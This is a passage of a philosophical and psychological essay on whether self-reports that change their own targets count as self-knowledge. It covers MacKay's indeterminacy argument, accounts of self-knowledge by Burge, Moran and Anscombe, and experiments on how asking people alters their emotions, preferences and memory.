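Whole groups can also be suggestible. Palacio-Vera models "trackers", who do whatever they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. His examples are bank runs for trackers and traffic jams for hermits. If everyone is a tracker and believes a public prediction, it can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing about a bank might be right when she announces that depositors will empty it tomorrow.

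*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses fixed points as a standard of honesty for forecasters. This is reasonable if there is only one fixed point, but if every report is a fixed point, no report could count as dishonest. The paper suggests relying on such a forecaster only in situations that have a single, desirable fixed point. The same advice would rule out treating the completely suggestible woman as a witness to her own earlier feelings. The mathematics does not settle the separate question of whether her reports count as knowledge of her *present* feelings.

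### MacKay's argument

The Scottish brain scientist Donald MacKay imagined a person who could look at any part of her own brain. She could never see some states of her visual system, because seeing them would change them. Someone else could describe those states to her, but this wouldn't work for the part of her brain that represents what she believes, because believing the description would change that part. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay’s Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) quotes MacKay's account of how the idea began at a meeting of the Ratio Club, a London discussion group, in about 1952.

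MacKay developed this into an argument about free will in a 1960 paper, *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, which Norman (2004) reconstructs in detail in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*. If the laws of physics settle everything that happens in a man's brain, a scientist who knows those laws and the state of his brain can write down a complete description of it and predict what he will choose. But the brain she describes contains no belief in her description. If he read the description and believed it, his brain would no longer match it, so the description is correct only if he doesn't believe it.

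The scientist could try to allow for this by looking for a fixed point, a description that will be accurate once the man has read and believed it. MacKay granted that she might find one, and that the man would be correct to believe it. But the description is accurate only if he believes it, so he would not be mistaken to reject it.

Norman also gives a shorter version that doesn't involve a scientist. A complete description of what a person believes has to include whether he believes that description. It can be true only if it is right about that, so its truth depends on whether he believes it.

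MacKay thought this made a person's own future unlike an eclipse. In a note to a later paper, *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he calls assent "unconditional" if anyone who accepts a theory and its data is committed to giving it, whether he likes it or not. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data has to accept their date for the next eclipse, since the eclipse will arrive on that date whatever he believes. MacKay argued that no complete prediction of a man's choice has an unconditional claim to his assent before he has made up his mind, and that he is free in that sense.

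MacKay's argument is compatible with Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 results. They asked whether some prediction would be correct given how people respond to it, and a fixed point meets that requirement. It does not meet MacKay's requirement that the prediction be correct *however* the person responds.

### Objections to MacKay

The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected in 1960 that a statement can be true even if one particular person can't believe it. For example, a man can't believe "He is mistaken in thinking that the shop is open" about himself while he still thinks the shop is open, but the statement may well be true for everyone. By the same reasoning, the scientist's secret description could be true, although the man it describes would make it false by believing it. MacKay replied by calling the secret prediction "valid" for detached observers and keeping the word "true" for propositions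 that hold for everyone. This looks more like a change of vocabulary than an answer. MacKay himself accepted that the man could look at the description afterward and agree that it had been right.

Another philosopher, J. W. N. Watkins, suggested putting the condition into the prediction. Everyone, including the man, could accept "If he doesn't hear about this, he will order tea." MacKay thought this disguised the difference between the man's position and the onlookers'. The onlookers know that he won't hear about it, so they can conclude that he will order tea, but the man can't.

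William Hasker's 1978 objection bears most directly on fixed points. He proposed that the scientist start with a prediction that ignores its own effect, calculate what the man would do if he heard it, and revise the prediction to match. She could repeat this until another revision would make no significant difference, then tell him the result. The woman in the waiting room used the same method to get from "6" to "4", and it has the same weakness here. It works if the brain responds mildly to predictions, but if it responds too strongly, the revisions may swing back and forth.

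MacKay did not take up this proposal. Norman thinks MacKay would have answered that brain cells fire partly by chance, so even a tiny difference between two successive predictions might matter. The procedure would also fail with a contrary man who orders coffee whenever someone predicts tea, and tea whenever someone predicts coffee. No prediction he hears about his order will come true, however accurate the predictions kept secret from him are.

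Hasker also argued that if the scientist has correctly calculated that the man will believe her prediction, then he *will* believe it. Rejecting it may be logically possible for him, but only in the sense that turning into a toad is. MacKay answered that the issue was whether the prediction would be equally accurate if the man didn't believe it, not what he was able to believe.

Hasker seems right that the scientist could rely on her prediction, and MacKay seems right that its accuracy would depend on the man's believing it. MacKay's point matters more for introspection. If a description becomes accurate only because a person accepts it, it does not meet the detection condition, since the state it describes did not exist beforehand.

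Hasker had a stronger argument about free will. He argued in a final reply that MacKay had set a standard no prediction could possibly meet, so when a particular prediction failed to meet it, that was a matter of logic and couldn't show that anyone was free. Coghill is more sympathetic but says the 1960 argument commits the modal fallacy, a mistake in reasoning about what is necessary and what is merely the case. He believes a version stated in terms of possible worlds would avoid it.

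Coghill also gives a counter-example. A scientist who examined his brain before a hotel breakfast could predict that he would have the full English without beans. If she told him, he would believe her and still have no beans. He admits that the example is trivial and doesn't show that he was *unable* to prove her wrong. But it does show how much MacKay's argument depends on the description being complete, just as Breuer's theorem depends on the observer having to tell every state apart. A complete description of Coghill's brain would have to change once he believed it, but the prediction about beans can stay the same because hearing it doesn't change his dislike of them.

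Ordinary self-reports are much closer to the prediction about beans than to a complete description of a brain. "I'm at 5" leaves out nearly everything going on in the woman's head, including whether she believes that she is at 5. If she came to believe it, her brain would change, but her nervousness could stay at 5. For a report like hers, any of the worked cases is logically possible, and only measurement can show how strongly her nervousness responds to what she says about it.

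## Is a self-report that makes itself true a piece of self-knowledge?

A completely suggestible woman becomes exactly as nervous as she says she is, so once she has spoken, she is never wrong about how she feels. Most people would hesitate to say that she knows herself unusually well. Yet several philosophers think that some of the most secure self-knowledge comes from self-fulfilling reports, which are true because making them brings about or includes what the person reports. If they are right, and feelings and motives work the same way, a defender of the five steps can claim that the woman's reports are knowledge too.

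### Reports that contain their targets

Nobody can falsely think "I am thinking about a banana", because thinking it involves thinking about a banana. The philosopher Tyler Burge built an account of self-knowledge on this kind of case in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a person thinks the thought and attributes it to herself in a single mental act. The attribution cannot be false because it contains the thought. In 1996 he extended the account to some judgements, such as "I judge, herewith, that there are physical entities", which a person makes in the act of reporting them.

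This guarantee covers few self-reports. "I have been thinking about bananas all morning" can be false, because thinking it at noon doesn't make it true of the morning. "I want a banana" and "I am nervous" can also be false, since a person can think those words without wanting a banana or being nervous.

In 1994, Sydney Shoemaker looked for containment in the brain, which let him cover pains and beliefs as well. He distinguished a mental state's *core* realization, the activity of a fairly narrow part of the brain, from its *total* realization, which also includes the wider network that this activity must belong to in order to be a pain or a belief. If the total realization of a pain is part of the total realization of believing that one is in pain, then nobody can have the belief without the pain. Shoemaker uses this overlap to explain why people are right about their pains, whereas Comte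 thought that a similar overlap ruled out self-observation.

Shoemaker's proposal is a conjecture about how brains work. Partial overlap would not be enough, because two states can share most of their brain activity and still occur separately. The fraternity initiation also counts against the proposal, since the blindfolded student seems to believe he is in pain when he isn't. Shoemaker would have to say either that the student is in pain or that he has not yet formed the belief.

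David Chalmers and David Papineau make the experience part of the judgement about it, which would ground a report as well as any report could be grounded. On Papineau's version, a person judges that she is having "the experience: ___", and the experience itself fills the blank, much as a customer might staple a scrap of cloth to an order form instead of writing "greenish blue". Chalmers holds that the quality of the experience partly constitutes the belief about it, so a slightly different quality would have made a different belief.

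One objection is that beliefs consist of concepts, and a twinge is not a concept. Defenders answer that a person can form a special concept of an experience by attending to it while it lasts. But then the judgement ends when the experience does, and Chalmers concedes that this limits its use in speech and in generalizing. Papineau thinks people can bring the experience back in imagination.

Chalmers's concession matters a great deal for self-reports. When the woman in the waiting room says "5", she has to place her feeling on a scale, presumably by comparing it with how she has felt at other times, and she may place it wrongly. Containment might protect her silent judgement that she feels like *this* from error, but that isn't the judgement she reports to her friend.

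*Introspective Knowledge of Experience and Its Role in Consciousness Studies* (Butler, 2011) similarly separates the experience from its description. Butler argues that people learn what a sneeze is like by sneezing, and that they never observe the experience as an object. Thinking about how to describe it is a further act of interpretation. He also quotes the philosopher Michael Tye, who says that a person acquainted with an experience in this way knows a *thing* and does not thereby know a truth. If Tye is right, a report can't express the most intimate knowledge people have of their experiences, because a report has to be true or false.

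### Living up to a description

McGeer's comparison of the speaker to a driver differs because, on her view, the description comes first and becomes true later. She writes that people use self-descriptions to strengthen tendencies that may have been only "nascent" when they first claimed them. A man who tells his friends that he is a committed vegetarian gives them a commitment to hold him to and gives himself another reason to refuse meat.

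If he had eaten sausages that morning, his statement was at best half true when he made it. It may become true over the following months, but by then he can also know it in the ordinary way, by remembering what he has eaten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone defends shaping oneself as a complete account of self-knowledge, since people clearly need more than that.

Richard Moran's account has no such delay. It builds on Gareth Evans's 1982 remark about the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" To answer it, a person thinks about the world and not about her own mind, just as she would if asked whether there *will* be a war. Moran adds that in answering she makes up her mind. Since people normally believe what they have just concluded, she can say what she believes without searching for the belief. Annalisa Coliva compares "I believe that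 *p*" to a performative, a statement such as "I promise" that performs the act it names. On her view, saying "I believe that *p*" commits the speaker to *p*.

This method works whether the belief is old or new. Suppose one man has known for years that Stanford is south of Berkeley, and another works it out from a map when asked. Both can correctly say "I believe that Stanford is south of Berkeley", but their answers don't show which of them believed it before he was asked. This is a serious limitation for a pollster who wants to know what voters thought before she called.

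Making up one's mind can also fail to produce the belief. A woman reads the accident statistics, concludes that flying is safe, and sincerely says she believes it, but then takes a fourteen-hour train journey to avoid the flight. Perhaps she half believes it, or has two conflicting beliefs. Either way, her statement is a worse guide to her state of mind than Moran's account suggests, although he could reply that it expresses what she is committed to believing.

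Decisions raise a related problem. Marušić (2012, *Belief and Difficult Action*) discusses promises and decisions to do things that the evidence suggests a person may well not do. His example is someone about to marry who has no track record and nothing to distinguish her from other equally committed people, many of whom will divorce. She can be certain that she is committed to staying married, but it is much less clear that she *knows* she will stay married, even after she makes the vow.

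### Dennett's comparison with fiction

Dennett sometimes compares people's reports about their own consciousness to statements in a novel. He suggests that people cannot be mistaken about their own consciousness, just as Arthur Conan Doyle could not be mistaken about the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this comparison can be read in two ways, and Dennett may not have a consistent view. On one reading, there are no facts about the chair, and none about consciousness. On the other, Doyle creates facts about the chair by writing about it, and people create facts about their experience by describing it.

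Only the second reading helps a defender of the five steps. If there is no fact about how nervous the woman feels, "5" isn't true of any state, including the altered one.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett also argued that there are no fixed facts about the stream of consciousness independent of particular probes, such as the friend's question. On this view, there may never have been a definite answer to how nervous the woman felt before he asked, so the question couldn't have distorted it. Dennett's view goes further than Bitbol and Petitmengin's because it removes the earlier level of nervousness that critics want to compare her answer with.

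One could reply that her pulse might have been fast before anybody spoke to her. Dennett could accept this as a fact about her body and deny that it settles what she felt. It is hard to see what evidence would refute or confirm his view.

The comparison with fiction has a weakness that doesn't depend on this dispute. Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in the next, and readers can accept the inconsistency because nothing else depends on the wound. If a patient says at noon that she is calm, and at one o'clock that she was nervous all morning, her doctor can't treat both statements as authoritative. Whatever she says about it, her nervousness may also make her hands shake or disturb her sleep.

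Dennett's more modest example is easier to accept. A diner who vaguely fancies fish says that he wants the trout. Before he ordered, he may not have preferred trout to salmon, but by ordering he commits himself to wanting the trout. This example is much closer to Moran's view than to the comparison with fiction.

### The detection condition

All of these accounts conflict with the detection condition, which requires the target to exist independently of the report. Burge's thought about a banana fails the condition because it comes into existence at the same time as the judgement, and the vegetarian's firm habit fails because it forms afterwards. A pain may have started an hour before anybody judged anything, but Chalmers's account still conflicts with the full condition, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also rules out a judgement that has its target as a part. The target must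 be separate from the judgement and cause it, as a fire sets off a smoke alarm.

By this standard, Burge's thinker has not introspected, and neither has the woman who forms an image of a pink elephant as she reports it.

The disagreement is about more than the word "introspection". The more substantial complaint is that you discover nothing by making a report that can't be wrong. A lost hiker who phones the rescue service and says "I'm here" can't be wrong, but he is still lost. Likewise, the suggestible woman can't learn how nervous she is by saying a number if any number would have been right.

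The complaint is too strong as a claim about what listeners learn. Someone who says "I'm thinking about a banana" tells her friend something he didn't know, because she could have been thinking about a pear. The complaint is more convincing about the speaker, who did not have to find anything out. The real disagreement between Burge and his critics is over whether she can know something without having found it out.

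### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A man writing a letter does not need to watch his hand to learn that he is writing one. He knows because he set out to write it.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, quote the example Anscombe used to explain how such knowledge differs from observation. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct the list. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective's record is wrong.

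This gives a useful test for self-reports. Suppose a woman says "I'm getting a tea" and presses the button for coffee. She corrects the mistake by pressing the right button, so her statement works like the shopping list. Now suppose she says "I'm at 5" when her nervousness is at 7. Calming down by two points wouldn't correct that mistake, so this statement works like the detective's record.

Anscombe's reply therefore succeeds for actions, but an intention amounts to knowledge only when the person carries it out. The woman who pressed the wrong button intended to get tea, but she wasn't getting it, so she did not know that she was.

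David Velleman went further and identified intentions with beliefs. As Holton summarizes the view in his lecture notes *Free Will XV*, an intention is a person's belief that she will do something because she has that very belief. Before she decides, she could truly say either "I'll have the soup" or "I'll have the salad", although the two are incompatible. Both orders are fixed points, as every number is for the suggestible woman. In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), Velleman calls her future epistemically open. The laws of nature may already have settled what she will eat, but describing the present correctly doesn't commit her to one particular description of her lunch.

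It seems odd to count a belief as knowledge if the believer had no evidence for it when she formed it. Velleman's defenders can answer that she has evidence as soon as she forms it, because she then knows that she intends to eat soup and that she usually does what she intends. This seems right, but the evidence comes too late to be her reason for choosing soup over salad. A man who keeps resolving to have salad and then ordering chips lacks such evidence.

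### A leap across a chasm

Epistemologists have a similar dispute about beliefs that affect the outside world. In a 2013 paper, Hilary Greaves imagined Bob, who is about to jump across a chasm and jumps better when he is confident. His chance of success equals his confidence, so if he is 60% confident, he has a 60% chance. How confident should he be if he wants his belief to be accurate?

Let *y* be his confidence, from 0 to 1. A standard way to score a belief's inaccuracy is to square its distance from the truth. If Bob makes the jump, the truth is 1 and his score is (1 − *y*)². If he falls, the truth is 0 and his score is *y*². Since he makes it with chance *y*, Konek and Levinstein calculate his expected inaccuracy as

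*y*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *y*)*y*² = *y*(1 − *y*).

This is 0.25 if he is 50% confident, 0.09 if he is 90% confident, and zero if he is certain either way. So under a theory that rewards any belief for ending up accurate, Bob should be certain either that he will succeed or that he will fall. The theory ranks the two equally, although Bob would presumably rather succeed.

Another of Greaves's cases shows the problem with such a theory more clearly. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with chance 1 − 0.5*x*, where *x* is her confidence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best option is then to be 50% confident about each, which gives a total expected inaccuracy of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front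 of her, all ten are sure to come out, and she can predict this perfectly. Her total inaccuracy is then only 1, from her false belief about the first child, so the theory implies that she should disbelieve what she plainly sees.

Greaves concluded that rational belief can't be a matter of getting the most accuracy by whatever means. Konek and Levinstein reply that it can still be a matter of accuracy if we distinguish the *act* of adopting a belief from the *state* of having it. An act is good if it changes the world in ways a person wants, while a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. Somebody who cares only about her total accuracy score might sensibly adopt a false belief about one child to raise that score, but she would then hold a belief that her own evidence contradicts.

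Konek and Levinstein test a state by asking whether a person in it should think that another state fits the facts better. If Bob is 60% confident that he will succeed, his chance of success is 60%. Given that chance, his expected inaccuracy is 0.24, while certainty of success would score a worse 0.4, so he has no reason to think certainty fits his situation better. The same reasoning applies at every level of confidence, so they conclude that Bob is rational whichever level he has. Emily, by contrast, is irrational if she denies that the child is there.

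They compare the wrong kind of accuracy to a way of choosing birthday presents. A man could buy his partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her wishes, but he would not have found out what she wanted. The comparison fits the suggestible woman well, except that she doesn't know she is giving herself the pill.

However, she passes Konek and Levinstein's test, as Bob does, because once she has said "8" and reached 8, no other number fits her feelings better. She would also have passed if she had said "2". Their account explains why she has nothing to correct, but it doesn't show that she had any insight into her feelings when she chose the number.

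Bob's case also can't explain how people know their own minds, because Konek and Levinstein assume that he can already tell how confident he is. If he couldn't, he could have a 60% chance of success without knowing it. So even Bob needs some ordinary access to his own confidence.

### Decisions, feelings and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that any one of these accounts covers all self-knowledge, although philosophers often defend one as if it had to. Anscombe's test suggests why one account would not be enough, since what counts as getting a report right depends on what the report is about.

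For decisions and commitments, a self-fulfilling report can be knowledge. If a friend asks the woman what she is going to drink and she says "tea", she can know the answer even if she made up her mind on the spot, because the choice is hers and she usually does what she says. Moran, Anscombe and Velleman disagree about the details, but each can explain this without supposing that she detects an inner state. None of them can explain how she would know that she had been leaning toward tea before he asked. If she says that she was, she is describing her earlier state of mind rather than making a decision, and she can be wrong about it.

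Beliefs are partly like this. A person can make up her mind about a question and then report her conclusion, but some of what people believe doesn't respond to their conclusions, as the train passenger shows.

Sensations and moods are mostly not up to the person who has them, so Moran's account doesn't fit them. Containment may secure the wordless judgement "I feel like this", but the detection condition still seems reasonable for anything a person can say out loud. It conflicts with the five steps less than it may appear to. In the original waiting-room example, the 5 existed before the woman answered and would have existed if she had stayed silent. Her report therefore isn't self-fulfilling, and it can fully meet the detection condition even though a question had disturbed the target.

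The example in which talking calms her is harder. She starts at 6, says "4", and ends up at 4 because she said it. If she worked this out from how she felt and how talking usually affects her, she knows she will be at 4 in the way she might know that a hot bath will relax her. She has detected the 6 and predicted the 4. If she picked the number without any such basis, she was right only by luck.

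The suggestible woman isn't right by luck, because her reports can't be wrong. Philosophers who think that a reliable way of forming true beliefs is enough for knowledge might say that she knows how she feels. But grounding requires that a different feeling would have produced a different report, and in her case the report produces the feeling. She hasn't yet noticed the feeling when she speaks. She can notice it afterward, and a second report based on what she noticed would have a much better claim to be introspective.

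None of the accounts shows that reports about past causes, such as the woman's claim about the coffee, are self-knowledge. A judgement made today can't contain yesterday's cause or bring it about, and nobody can commit herself to having acted for a reason.

The exception is a reason for something a person still believes or is still doing. An engineer asked why she thinks a bridge is unsafe may look at her notes and settle on the cracks in the third pier. From then on, her belief may rest on the cracks, even if a colleague's gloomy remark first persuaded her. Her answer, "because of the cracks," could explain either why she holds the belief now or how she came to hold it. In this case, it would be right only about why she holds it now.

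## How far does asking change what people feel, think and choose?

If the friend in the waiting room asks the woman how nervous she is, he cannot find out how nervous she would have been if he had not asked. Psychologists address this problem by randomly dividing people into two groups and questioning only one. If the groups then differ on something researchers can measure without asking, such as heart rate or a test score, the questioning probably caused the difference. Psychologists call this effect reactivity.

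A control group shows the average effect of asking, but not how any one person would have felt if they hadn't been asked, or whether the answers were accurate. Few of the experimenters checked accuracy, so most of these experiments test only the second step of the argument, that reporting changes the target, and not the third, that the report describes the changed target correctly.

### Angry people and a questionnaire

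Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, recruited 112 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and analysed results from 102. Participants counted backward by sevens or thirteens from five-digit numbers. An evaluator who sounded annoyed and incompetent told some of them over an intercom that they were doing badly, which was meant to make them angry. Others heard the same criticism in a warm, matter-of-fact tone, meant to make them blame themselves and feel ashamed. The rest took prompts from a computer and heard no criticism.

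Before and after the counting, half the people in each group rated 14 feelings, such as "proud" and "ashamed", and said how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "I am losing my temper". The other half answered the same number of questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam. Then everyone did a memory task with an experimenter who spoke neutrally, while sensors recorded their heart activity.

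Among angry participants, the hearts of those who had answered questions about webcams were pumping 1.74 litres a minute more than at rest, compared with 0.35 litres more for those who had rated their feelings. Blood vessels had also narrowed in the group that rated their feelings, while the webcam group's had widened. The difference in blood flow is about 1.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical spread between people), which is a very large effect for a questionnaire. But the two groups had only 17 and 18 people, and small groups often produce exaggerated effects.

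The questionnaire made no significant difference to blood flow in the ashamed participants or in those who heard no criticism. Kassam and Mendes suspect that answering it made angry people dwell on their anger, whereas ashamed people dwell on themselves anyway. They didn't test this, and they mention other possibilities. For instance, admitting to anger may be embarrassing, or the warm evaluator may have produced a weaker emotion. The ten statements could also have had more effect than the ratings of feelings.

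However, the questionnaire had no detectable effect on blood pressure, and observers who watched silent videos of the participants saw no difference between those who had rated their feelings and those who hadn't.

Kassam and Mendes used the ratings as an intervention. They did not check whether the ratings matched what participants felt before or after the ratings changed it, and it is not obvious how they could have. Earlier researchers had linked anger with increased blood flow, which fits the participants who answered questions about webcams, but many of those researchers had also asked their participants how they felt. Kassam and Mendes suggest that anger may have more than one bodily pattern, including one for anger that a person dwells on. If so, a participant who said "I'm angry" could have been right about both states, because the words don't distinguish between them.

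### Putting a name to a feeling

Many therapists encourage people to name their feelings, and brain scans seemed to explain why that might help. Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues (2007) reported in *Putting Feelings Into Words* that naming emotions reduced the response of the amygdala, a brain region that reacts strongly to threats. This result is the usual evidence that describing a feeling calms it.

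The brain-scan research on naming emotions is weaker evidence about self-reports than it looks. As Kassam and Mendes describe it, participants named the emotions in faces that the researchers showed them, which is not introspection. A drop in amygdala activity also isn't a direct measure of how participants felt, so the scans can't show whether a self-report would have matched their prior state or the altered one.

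*Subjective responses to emotional stimuli during labeling, reappraisal, and distraction* (2011) comes closer, with four studies of what people said they felt. In the first, people reported less distress when they named the emotional content of unpleasant pictures than when they only looked at them. But people rated their distress in both conditions, so the comparison shows only what naming adds when people are already being asked how they feel. It also relies on their ratings being accurate.

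Later brain studies complicate the idea that naming emotions calms people down. *Current and lasting effects of affect labeling on late positive potential (LPP)* used scalp electrodes to record a brain response to unpleasant pictures. The response was larger while people named emotions than while they just looked or did a matching task. When the same pictures were shown again immediately afterwards, the response was smaller for those where people had named an emotion. Some of this reduction lasted well beyond the task.

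The amygdala showed a similar reversal in *Affect Labeling During Pictorial Encoding Enhances Their Recognition and Reduces Amygdalar Responses*. Naming was associated with more activity at first, which seems to contradict the 2007 result, but with less when people later had to recognize the unpleasant pictures. The initial increase was stronger for neutral pictures, so part of it may have come from the effort of finding a word. According to the paper, the results may also depend on the particular naming and comparison tasks.

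If naming one's own feelings follows the same course, a report could go out of date quickly. For example, if searching for the word "anxious" briefly makes a man more anxious and then leaves him calmer, his report might be accurate while he is choosing the word but not by the time his wife replies.

Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, define affect labeling as identifying one's *own* current emotional experience and putting it into words. They describe a theory on which the label helps turn an undifferentiated feeling into a definite emotion. On this theory, someone who feels vaguely bad and says "I'm angry" may become angry partly by saying it. That would give some support to a defender of the five steps. But if the same feeling would have become shame had she said "I'm ashamed", she is close to the completely suggestible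 woman.

### Jam and posters

Asking people *why* they feel something has a better-documented effect than asking what they feel. In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. The students' ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters when they analysed why they liked or disliked the jams. In the classroom version that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe, the control group lists reasons for choosing a college major, so both groups write about reasons but only one thinks about jam.

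Wilson and Schooler also studied how 243 students chose their courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did.

But agreement with experts is a poor test of self-knowledge, because a student who prefers the jam that experts like least may be right about what she likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) recognized this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and looked for a standard that came from the participants themselves.

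In one experiment, 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter then threw their answers away. The other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women rated the posters anonymously. Each was then unexpectedly offered a poster as a gift and chose one while nobody was watching.

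Twenty of the 21 women who hadn't analysed their reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. Their ratings also differed. The control group gave a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon an average of 3.9 out of 9, while the women who gave reasons rated it 6.2.

Wilson and colleagues think the paintings' appeal was hard to put into words, while the good points of a funny cat were easy to state. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although the control group didn't much care for those posters. The women who gave reasons then seem to have adopted the attitude their reasons suggested. The correlation between the liking implied by a woman's reasons and her later ratings averaged 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

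This is some of the best evidence for the third step. The women's ratings predicted which poster each woman took a few minutes later, and did so about as well among those who had analysed their reasons as among those who hadn't. Nobody measured what the women thought of the posters beforehand, so their earlier preferences can only be inferred from the control group. But if analysis did change their preferences, the ratings described the new ones fairly well.

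The new preferences don't seem to have lasted. When they chose their posters, the women who had analysed their reasons rated them at least as highly as the control group rated theirs. About 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned 40 of the women in the study and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied than the control group, by about half a standard deviation.

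Wilson and colleagues suggest that once a woman had the cat on her wall and was no longer looking for reasons to like it, her usual taste returned. This fits their earlier finding that attitudes people state after analysing their reasons predict their later behaviour poorly. But the explanation doesn't account for why the women who analysed their reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than the control women who took one, since they had presumably chosen what they liked all along. The groups were too small for this to count heavily against it, and only six of the women reached by telephone had analysed their reasons and taken a humorous poster.

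A woman who lists her reasons and then says "I like the cat best" may therefore be describing her altered preference correctly, even if her answer is a poor guide to which poster she'd enjoy having on her wall next month. Similarly, "because it's funny" might correctly explain why she picked the cat, even if humor wouldn't have affected her judgment without the exercise.

The effect has limits. Women who had taken few art courses seemed to change their ratings most, perhaps because their views were less settled. Wilson and colleagues doubt that analysing reasons would change a person's opinion of a can opener much, since the obvious reasons for liking one are probably the real ones. In another study, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once, so the effect doesn't appear to build up with repetition. Paying attention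 to a feeling without explaining it didn't disrupt attitudes in the same way, though it could strengthen the feeling, which fits Hill's comparison of attention with a volume control.

### Thinking aloud

A person solving a problem can report her thoughts as she has them. Comte said this was impossible, and Titchener said it interfered with the thoughts. Psychologists have since tested Titchener's claim many times by having people say whatever passes through their minds as they work.

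*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews research on thinking aloud and other ways of asking people about their own thinking. It describes a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 94 comparisons between people who spoke their thoughts and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. Simply voicing thoughts had no detectable effect on performance (the correlation was −0.03), but people who had to *explain* their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Both voicing and explaining thoughts made people slower.

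People who think aloud take longer to finish a task but usually get the same result. Explaining their thinking adds a step to the work itself, so it can change the result.

Explaining helps people solve problems, but it left some women with a poster they didn't want. A likely reason is that a puzzle has a right answer, which extra thought can help a person find. Liking Monet is a matter of taste, and looking for good arguments can lead a person away from what they like.

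An average near zero may also hide effects in particular groups and tasks. Double and Birney cite a study in which older adults who thought aloud gained about 11 IQ points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud did not affect performance on three other tasks. Wilson and colleagues mention experiments in which people who tried to put their thinking into words did worse at problems that depend on a sudden insight. People who described faces also had more trouble remembering them.

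Equal scores don't prove that the thinking was the same, since people can reach the same answer in different ways. They also don't show that people described their thoughts correctly, because the meta-analysis compared only performance with and without talking. It does show that people can report some kinds of thinking as it happens without harming their performance. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reporting must seriously disturb thinking because the same mind does both.

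### Predicting one's own memory

Students often judge how well they have learned something, which researchers call making a judgment of learning. *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?* (Ingendahl and Undorf, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants saw word pairs such as "guitar – music" for six seconds each. After two seconds, half the participants had to estimate the chance that they would later remember "music" when they saw "guitar", while the rest kept studying.

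For decades researchers assumed that making such estimates did not affect memory, because learners were presumably making them anyway. An early meta-analysis by Double, Birney and Walker, *A meta-analysis and systematic review of reactivity to judgements of learning*, seemed to support this. They found an average effect of only 0.054 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence now suggests the opposite. In *Do Immediate Judgments of Learning Alter Memory Performance?* (2025), Ingendahl, Halamish and Undorf pooled 175 experiments with 15,079 adults and found that estimating how well they would remember something improved their memory of it by 0.22 standard deviations. Making the estimates improved memory by 0.44 for related pairs such as "guitar – music", but reduced it by 0.09 for unrelated pairs such as "bone – music". There were signs that experiments showing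 a benefit were more likely to be published, so the true benefit may be smaller.

The phrase "reporting changes the target" covers both making a judgment and expressing it, and these experiments also help to separate the two. In *Judgments of learning modify memory even when made covertly*, Halamish, Meer and Undorf (2026) compared percentages, rating scales and yes-or-no answers, and also had people make the judgment silently. Memory changed in every case, except when people put little effort into the silent judgments. Halamish and colleagues conclude that memory changes because people assess their learning, not because they turn the assessment into a number. In the waiting room, the friend's question might likewise affect the woman even if she never answered it.

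It is less clear why assessing matters. Assessing may draw attention to the connection between the words, or take time away from studying them. It may also lead people to concentrate on the easy pairs because they realize they won't remember everything. Ingendahl and colleagues found that none of these explanations fits all the results.

The harm to unrelated pairs seems to come from changes in how people study. Ingendahl's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *On Reactivity to Immediate Judgments of Learning*, reports that the harm disappeared when learners were told which study strategy to use. Those learners still used the same brain to learn and to make their estimates, so that alone can't have caused the harm.

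Other effects depend on the material. Ingendahl found no effect when people studied general-knowledge facts. Double, Tran and Goldwater (2025), in *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery*, report that the estimates made people worse at discovering rules. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* reports that the estimates also lead people to choose more material to study again, so they can affect choices as well as memory.

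Researchers normally check such an estimate against a later test, which measures memory after the request for an estimate has changed it. Suppose a student would remember 60% of the related pairs if nobody asked her for estimates, and 70% if somebody did. If she predicts 72%, her estimate is 2 points above her test score but 12 points above what she would have remembered without being asked.

Her prediction still isn't self-fulfilling. If assessing her memory improves it whatever number she gives, a prediction of 30% would have been badly wrong. She can be right about the altered state simply because she judged it well.

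### How confident are you?

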